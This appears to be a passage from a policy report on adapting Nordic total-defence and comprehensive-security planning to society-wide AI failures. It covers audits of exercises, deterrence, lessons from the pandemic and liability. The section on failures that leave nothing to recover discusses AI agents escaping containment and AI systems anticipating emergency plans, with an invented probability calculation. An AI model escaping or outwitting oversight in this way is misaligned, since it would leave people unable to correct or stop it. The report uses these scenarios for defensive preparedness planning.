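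An auditor can check for this by asking for the pass marks, proof that they were set before the exercise, and the controllers' log of times. Without the log, the auditor has no evidence that anyone measured performance. A long series of exercises in which players meet every pass mark suggests that the tests are too easy or that players knew what was coming.

Attendance figures also need checking. For TIETO24, Huoltovarmuusorganisaatio counted about 750 designated participants and 668 who joined the game, whereas Teknologiateollisuus gives 850 designated participants. None of these figures measures how many people could now run their service without its usual systems.

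Lessons also go unused. In TIETO24, participants again criticised how well prepared players were for the game, although the organisers had taken steps to improve this. The repeated complaint suggests that those steps did not work. The head of the body that runs GridEx, a North American power grid exercise, told reporters that lessons are of no use unless people put them into practice (Daily Energy Insider's *GridEx VII's security exercise shows need for industry and government to talk*). The organisers published lessons from the November 2025 exercise on 2 March, about four months later, according to the American Public Power Association. That pace would suit AI better than a follow-up after a year.

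An auditor can check whether anyone acted on the last report by picking five of its findings and asking, for each one, to see the changed contract, the new rota or the result of a second test. A note that a working group is considering the matter should not count as action.

The most serious distortion in an exercise comes from firms that do not take part. If a consultant plays the AI vendor, the duty officer always answers and knows what to do, which might not happen in a real failure. Some of the authorities at TIETO24 did not play their real roles either, and some players wished they had. Small suppliers are a particular worry. A survey of member companies published in November found small firms poorly prepared for emergencies, which may endanger larger firms too, according to Helsingin seudun kauppakamari's *Kysely jäsenyrityksiltä* (2026). A software company with six employees can hardly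 spare two of them for a three-day game, even if every hospital in the region uses its product. The supply agency could pay for their time or hold a two-hour version by phone.

An auditor can find the firms missing from an exercise by comparing the list of participants with the register of what each service depends on. If a supplier did not take part and its failure would stop the service, the plan for that failure is untested. The auditor can also arrive unannounced, choose one ward and ask its staff to work for an hour without the AI tool, which stays on standby in case a patient needs it.

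## Where the Nordic model does not fit AI failures

The Nordic model has gaps because AI failures differ from the wars, storms and epidemics its planners had in mind. Extra rules could fill most of these gaps, but they cannot help with a failure that leaves nobody able to recover.

### A danger that society has bought

Total defence treats danger as something that comes from outside, such as a Soviet attack on Finland. It therefore offers little guidance when the danger comes from a tool that an organisation wanted, such as a hospital's referral software. By the time an AI tool fails, managers may have reorganised whole departments around it, and the people who have to switch it off are often the ones who chose it.

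*Civil Defence in Europe* (Edwards, Eriksson and colleagues, 2026), a study by the International Institute for Strategic Studies (IISS) and the Swedish Defence Research Agency, distinguishes a country's exposure to shocks from its preparedness for them. A country that imports a critical good from one supplier can stockpile it to soften a disruption, but it still depends on that supplier. Finding other suppliers reduces its exposure. Finland cannot move away from Russia, so its planners had to concentrate on preparedness. With AI, a country can also reduce its exposure by not using a tool in some services.

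Asking officials to bear this in mind is unlikely to be enough. In the 1980s Sweden encouraged planners to consider preparedness when they designed new buildings and districts. The initiative ended in the 1990s. Edwards and colleagues cite research that found it had little practical effect, partly because it lacked a method and funding. An AI version could work faster, since organisations replace software much more often than buildings, but it would have to include the power to delay a purchase. For example, a benefits agency might have to pass a test of its manual fallback before it could lay off the staff who read applications.

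The Finnish model has long covered more than threats from enemies. *The Legal Foundations of Finland's Model of Comprehensive Security* (Paasonen and Widlund, 2026) notes that it includes threats to information systems, for example. Finland has also planned for decades around imported fuel, which, like AI, is useful and something society chose to depend on. But most of the planning still starts after the thing has been bought. A rule on adoption would close much of this serious gap.

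### Failures that spread in minutes

An AI failure could spread faster than the Nordic model's institutions can respond. Calling up reservists takes days, and Finland's Security Committee meets about once a month. CrowdStrike's faulty update disabled millions of computers in the 78 minutes before the company withdrew it. In January 2003, the Slammer worm infected more than 90% of the vulnerable computers on the internet within about ten minutes. AI agents have not yet spread that fast, but a program that doubled its number of copies every ten minutes would have 64 times as many after an hour and 4,096 times as many after two.

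Mobilisation was late and confused when Germany invaded Norway in April 1940, so in 1949 the Norwegian government ordered officers to resist any armed attack and mobilise their units without waiting for instructions. Swedish wartime brochures likewise told citizens that any announcement that resistance should cease was false. Both countries made a difficult decision in advance so that nobody would have to make it under pressure. A standing order that lets the person on shift stop a suspect AI model follows the same principle.

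Slower institutions also have much to do after the first hour. Delta Air Lines cancelled about 7,000 flights over the five days after the CrowdStrike update, and the cancellations continued long after CrowdStrike had withdrawn the faulty file. Finding and correcting thousands of wrong benefit decisions could take weeks, which is enough time to call in retired caseworkers or borrow staff from another region.

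Speed is a problem mainly in the first few hours, when there is no time for meetings and the response has to rely on automatic cut-offs and standing orders. Standing orders work best when the trigger is obvious, as an invasion would be to a Norwegian officer. An AI failure may be harder to recognise, because a nurse may see only one oddly ranked referral.

### Accidents cannot be deterred

Total defence is meant to prevent war as well as help a country survive it. If an attacker expects hospitals, power and government to keep working, an attack looks less worthwhile. Edwards and colleagues call this deterrence by denial, and they see deterrence as an important difference between total defence and ordinary civil protection. *Resilience through total defence* (Wrange, Bengtsson and Brommesson, 2024) also describes total defence as a way for states, typically small ones, to make their defences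 a stronger deterrent. But preparation can't deter a software fault, which is just as likely to reach a well-prepared hospital as a badly prepared one.

Preparing for accidents is worth less than preparing for comparable attacks, because accidents cannot be deterred. Suppose an attack has a 2% chance of happening each year and would cost €10 billion, for an expected loss of €200 million a year. Preparations that halve the damage save €100 million a year, or €150 million if they also deter half the attacks. For an accident with the same likelihood and cost, the same preparations would save only €100 million, a third less.

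Deterrence can still help in the misuse scenario. A criminal group earns less from ransoms if its victims can restore their own data, and a hostile state gains less from an attack that causes only a short disruption. Governments can also make accidents less likely, though indirectly, by requiring developers to pay for the damage, which gives them more reason to test updates. It is much less clear that anyone can deter an AI agent, and the UK AI Security Institute's replay of its July incident gives little reason to think so.

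Habits formed for deterrence may even make AI failures harder to handle. A country that wants to look strong has reason to hide its weaknesses, but organisations prevent accidents partly by publishing their mistakes. People who expect an attack may also mistake an accident for one. When Spain and Portugal lost power in April 2025, claims of a Russian cyberattack spread within minutes, and outlets including CNN Portugal repeated them. Russia was not responsible, according to Edwards and colleagues. In a shared malfunction, a similar mistake could send investigators looking for hackers while the faulty model stayed in use.

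So AI preparedness must be justified mainly by the damage it would limit. Governments should use liability and safety rules to make accidents less likely, and should publish what went wrong after each accident unless attackers could still exploit the details.

### Failures that leave nothing to recover

Resilience only helps if people are left who can recover. In the most extreme loss-of-control scenarios, AI systems become far more capable than the people trying to stop them, and humanity either dies out or permanently loses the ability to decide its own future. Backups such as paper forms and spare laptops would not help. The AI systems might also anticipate the emergency plan, particularly if officials had used AI to write it.

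A similar objection applied to nuclear war, and the Nordic countries built shelters anyway. Finland has about 50,500 of them, with room for 4.8 million people. A shelter is useless right beside the explosion, but fifty kilometres away it may save someone from radioactive fallout. Loss of control over AI also varies in severity, and the incidents of July 2026 were at the mild end. A country that can find escaped agents quickly and manage without the affected systems has a better chance of stopping a small incident from growing.

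Suppose AI agents escape 100 times over several years, and each escape independently has a 1% chance of growing beyond recovery. The chance that at least one does so is about 63%. Halving the risk from each escape through better containment lowers that chance to about 39%, preventing 90 of the escapes lowers it to about 10%, and doing both lowers it to about 5%. These figures are invented, but they show why a country cannot rely on containing one incident after another.

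The calculation also assumes that containment works equally well each time. If AI systems become more capable, a response that worked against ten escapes could fail against the eleventh, and the earlier successes might have made officials overconfident. A preparedness plan should therefore state that it addresses extreme scenarios only by stopping smaller incidents early. Preventing them depends on limits on what developers build and release, which no Nordic civil defence agency can set.

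### Small countries with high trust

Wrange and colleagues describe total defence as typical of small states but not limited to them. Finland has about 5.6 million people, so its leaders can get to know one another on a course for fifty people. Finns also tend to trust strangers and public bodies. In international surveys between 2017 and 2022, more than 60% of people in each of the five Nordic countries said most people can be trusted, compared with fewer than 40% in the United States.

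There is good evidence that trust helps in a crisis. A study of 177 countries and territories during the COVID-19 pandemic (Bollyky and colleagues, *The Lancet*, 2022) found lower infection rates where people trusted the government and each other more. Scores on standard indices of pandemic preparedness were not meaningfully associated with infection rates. The link with trust is also only an association, so something else about trusting countries may explain part of it. *Towards more systemic crisis governance* (Vogt, Taskinen and colleagues, 2026) concludes that trust in institutions made people in Finland more willing to accept restrictions and vaccines.

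But high trust can fall. In the OECD's surveys, the share of Finns with high or moderately high trust in their national government fell from 61% in 2021 to 47% in 2023. The 2023 average was 39% across the OECD and 27% in Britain. Edwards and colleagues compare trust to critical infrastructure because it takes a long time to build and can disappear quickly.

*From Bowling Alone to Fighting Together* (Sharples, 2025), a master's dissertation comparing Finland, Sweden and the UK, argues that a shared goal matters even more than trust. Low trust slows adoption of a whole-of-society system, but working together on preparedness can build trust over time. Without agreement on the threat, however, Sharples argues that the system fails. Three countries are too few to establish this, but reaching such agreement is a real difficulty with AI. Most Finns recognise Russia as a threat. People disagree much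 more about AI, and many of those who worry about it also use it every day.

A divided country could choose a narrower goal that both AI enthusiasts and people who fear AI can support, such as keeping an emergency line working when a model fails. The government could begin with measures that require little trust, such as legal duties, contracts and timed tests with published results. Voluntary pools, in which competing firms discuss their weaknesses, would be harder to copy. If people doubt the government, an order to stop using a popular model should come with evidence that independent experts can check, and doctors may be better than ministers at explaining the order to patients.

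Conscription is probably the easiest part of the Nordic model to do without. It gives a country trained people and a habit of serving, but most AI failures call for caseworkers, nurses and engineers who already know the affected service. Poland, with about 37 million people, has also shown that a larger country can organise volunteers locally. Its Territorial Defence Forces help with natural disasters and border security, and Edwards and colleagues regard them as a success.

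Size can also be an advantage. The United States can regulate the main American developers directly, whereas Finland has to work through contracts and the EU. In large countries, the national government could regulate developers while regions of five or ten million people plan for AI failures in their own hospitals and benefits systems. But sharing power with regions can be dangerous in a divided country. In Yugoslavia, which also practised total defence, each republic had its own territorial defence force, and in 1991 Slovenia's fought the federal army. Regional AI plans do not carry the danger of armed conflict, but regions that distrust the national government might hide faults from it or refuse to share scarce specialists. The national plan should settle in advance how regions will report faults and share specialists in a crisis.

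### How well the model works at home

Edwards and colleagues call the Nordic systems a strong blueprint but find that readiness falls short even in Sweden and Finland because reforms are hard to carry out. A Swedish government agency helped produce the study, so it had little reason to exaggerate Sweden's problems. However, the study is an initial assessment and does not measure how quickly services recover.

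Coordination is the main difficulty. An army has a chain of command, whereas civil defence depends on agencies, municipalities, companies and associations that mostly cannot give each other orders. Coordination is especially hard in Sweden, where government agencies are largely independent and work together by agreement. Sweden now divides responsibility among 12 preparedness sectors, such as energy and health care, and also by geography, from municipalities up to six civil defence regions. How the two structures should work together is still partly unsettled, and a public inquiry is examining who may direct whom.

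An AI failure could quickly expose uncertainty over whether sector or regional authorities set priorities. If a faulty model affected hospitals, banks and food deliveries in the same northern county, each sector authority might want the county's few available specialists for its own service, while the regional authorities would want to rank needs across the whole county. Sweden should decide whose priorities prevail. An exercise that starts with a shortage of specialists would show whether everyone had understood that decision.

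Sweden raised its crisis preparedness budget from 5.7 billion kronor in 2023 to 10.1 billion in 2026, but it is rebuilding from a low base. Spending is also a poor measure of readiness. NATO members have agreed to spend 1.5% of GDP on security-related purposes such as civil preparedness, but the official description of what counts is under 20 words long. A government could meet the target by relabelling spending it had already planned, and could easily call some of it "AI resilience".

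### What the pandemic revealed

The COVID-19 pandemic tested these systems far more severely than any exercise. In a project funded by the Finnish government, Vogt and colleagues reviewed research on the whole Finnish response and added interviews, surveys and workshops. They found that Finland coped well overall, and they credit its strong institutions, comprehensive security model and previously established cooperation. But they also call the preparedness system "institutionally strong but systemically vulnerable". Agencies kept information to themselves, and it was sometimes unclear who had authority. These problems grew as the crisis went on.

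The worst failure was in the supply of protective equipment. When Finland's Ministry of Social Affairs and Health released emergency stocks to hospitals, it said in *The Finnish State will ensure the sufficiency of protective equipment* that Finland was well prepared and had a good number of protective items. Yet the country was short of them until late spring 2020, according to SGI's *Finland* (2021), a report on the country's governance, and some of the released equipment was past its expiry date. The National Emergency Supply Agency then bought masks that were unfit for hospitals, for €10 million according to The Nomad Today, and the agency's chief executive resigned.

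The National Audit Office of Finland judged supplies as a whole more favourably. Apart from protective equipment, Finland prevented disruptions in the most important sectors, and the emergency supply fund quickly paid to keep essential shipping running. The auditors recommended that the supply agency prepare to bring in people with purchasing skills during a crisis. An agency that suddenly needed computing capacity would also risk buying something unsuitable from an unfamiliar seller. It should approve several suppliers in advance and name the engineers who will test what those suppliers deliver.

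Sweden did worse at the start of the pandemic. In *Sweden in the pandemic*, the Coronavirus Commission found that the country had prepared inadequately, responded slowly and relied mainly on voluntary measures. The commission also described disease control as "decentralised and fragmented", according to The Local's *What's the Coronavirus Commission?* Cyprus Mail's *Sweden acted too slowly as pandemic swept country, commission finds* (2021) reports that Sweden introduced measures later than its Nordic neighbours.

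The commission's final report was less negative about the outcome. According to Bloomberg's *Swedish Covid Inquiry Finds Fault With Nation's Initial Response* (2022), the commission concluded that Sweden did relatively well, with some of the lowest excess mortality in Europe in 2020 and 2021, but still thought that tougher measures at the outset "would have bought time". Low excess mortality does not prove that Sweden was well prepared, because the population's health and living conditions also affect mortality.

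Finland is a fairer test of the Nordic model than Sweden, which had dismantled most of its civil defence before the pandemic. But Vogt and colleagues say Finland was "by no means an outlier" in Europe in how it governed the crisis, so countries without comprehensive security may have managed about as well. The pandemic also gave governments weeks to react, and everyone knew that a virus was the cause. In a shared AI malfunction, governments might have less time and might not know the cause.

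Two of the Finnish lessons apply directly to AI emergencies. People often could not tell whether a restriction was binding or only advice, so when authorities warn about a suspect model, they should state clearly whether hospitals must stop using it. Vogt and colleagues also want governments to make crisis decisions in stages and for limited periods, with dates for review. That approach would suit suspending a model on early, uncertain evidence.

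### Whether preparing weakens prevention

Some people may object that preparing society for AI failures makes those failures more acceptable. If hospitals and benefits agencies can cope with a faulty model, its developer may feel less pressure to test it, and politicians may think they have dealt with the problem. Similarly, levees can encourage people to build on land that would otherwise seem too dangerous, so the damage is greater when one breaks.

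Preparedness can also increase the pressure on companies. After the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, American regulators required operators to have workable emergency plans for the surrounding area. On Long Island, a power company finished building the Shoreham plant, but the county concluded that it could not evacuate residents safely and refused to take part in the plan. The lack of a credible plan counted against the company because it needed one to operate, and Shoreham never opened commercially. Tested fallbacks also strengthen a government's position in dealing with AI developers.

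The objection to preparing is strongest when taxpayers fund the fallbacks, the recovery and the compensation, because a developer then saves money by leaving faults for others to deal with. Governments can reduce this problem by making developers and commercial users pay towards preparedness and by holding them liable for damage they could reasonably have prevented. They should also avoid relaxing a safety rule just because society has become better at coping with failures. If governments take these steps, refusing to prepare would mostly make patients and people claiming benefits suffer for a developer's carelessness.

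### Whether it widens state power

Political scientists say that leaders securitise an issue when they present it as a threat so serious that it justifies exceptional measures. *Securitisation and Finnish Comprehensive Security Model* (Shagufta, 2025), a master's thesis, applies this idea to Finland's 2017 and 2025 strategies but does not judge whether the effects are harmful. A government that securitised AI might demand records of who uses which model, use secrecy rules to hide embarrassing failures, or suspend systems for political reasons.

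Finland has tried to keep planning for comprehensive security separate from the legal powers of authorities. Paasonen and Widlund explain that the government, in its 2012 resolution on comprehensive security, did not intend the term to be a legal concept that gives authorities new powers. When a later bill on the Government Situation Centre mentioned comprehensive security in its first section, some of those consulted objected, and the drafters removed the term. Authorities therefore have to base their powers on specific laws, which Parliament can debate and courts can interpret.

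That separation is worth copying, but it has limits, because a related term can bring new powers even if the planning term does not. Paasonen and Widlund note that broad security terms are often ambiguous, partly by design, which gives whoever is in office some freedom to interpret them. Finland did add a related term, national security, to its constitution when it was preparing its intelligence laws. The amendment allowed legislation to limit the secrecy of communications to gather information about serious threats.

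Experience from the pandemic is partly reassuring. Vogt and colleagues found that Parliament's Constitutional Law Committee provided a working forum for assessing restrictions and that the authorities overseeing legality acted quickly. But officials were inconsistent in judging whether measures were necessary and proportionate. Vogt and colleagues recommend putting graduated crisis procedures into ordinary law where possible, and this would also be the best approach for AI. For example, a register of AI dependencies should list services and suppliers, and the law should forbid officials from using it to track individual users. Questions such as copyright and jobs should stay with the ministries that normally handle them.

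### What other kinds of planning would add

Pandemic planners know how to look for dangers that no one has identified yet. Vogt and colleagues found that testing wastewater and sequencing virus genomes gave Finland early warning of new variants. An AI equivalent would regularly run the same test cases through widely used models and look for unexpected changes. Governments must also notify the World Health Organization within 24 hours of judging that an event may be an international health emergency. A similar rule for AI would help small countries, but it would still depend on governments being honest.

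Nuclear planning is better than the Nordic model at assigning responsibility for a dangerous technology that society has chosen to use. A nuclear plant's operator usually has to prepare for an accident before running the reactor, and in many countries it is liable for damage even without proof of negligence. The Nordic model has no such rules for AI developers. Nuclear history also shows the danger of relying on voluntary warnings. Workers at Sweden's Forsmark plant detected radioactive contamination on 28 April 1986, two days after the Chernobyl explosion and before the Soviet Union had announced the accident. Governments agreed a convention on early notification that September. Escaped AI agents might be harder for neighbouring countries to detect, so an AI agreement would need some way to inspect developers' records.

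Financial regulators have the most experience with private firms whose failures spread quickly to one another. In March 2023 customers withdrew $42 billion from Silicon Valley Bank in a single day, and regulators closed it the next morning. Regulators test many banks against the same hypothetical crisis to find shared weaknesses, and they require large banks to plan for their own collapse. They could require a frontier AI developer to write a similar plan, showing how hospitals would keep access to its models if it went bankrupt and which staff would keep the models running. But having a plan does not commit anyone to using it. When Credit Suisse was failing in 2023, the Swiss authorities set aside the resolution plan they had prepared and arranged a takeover by UBS.
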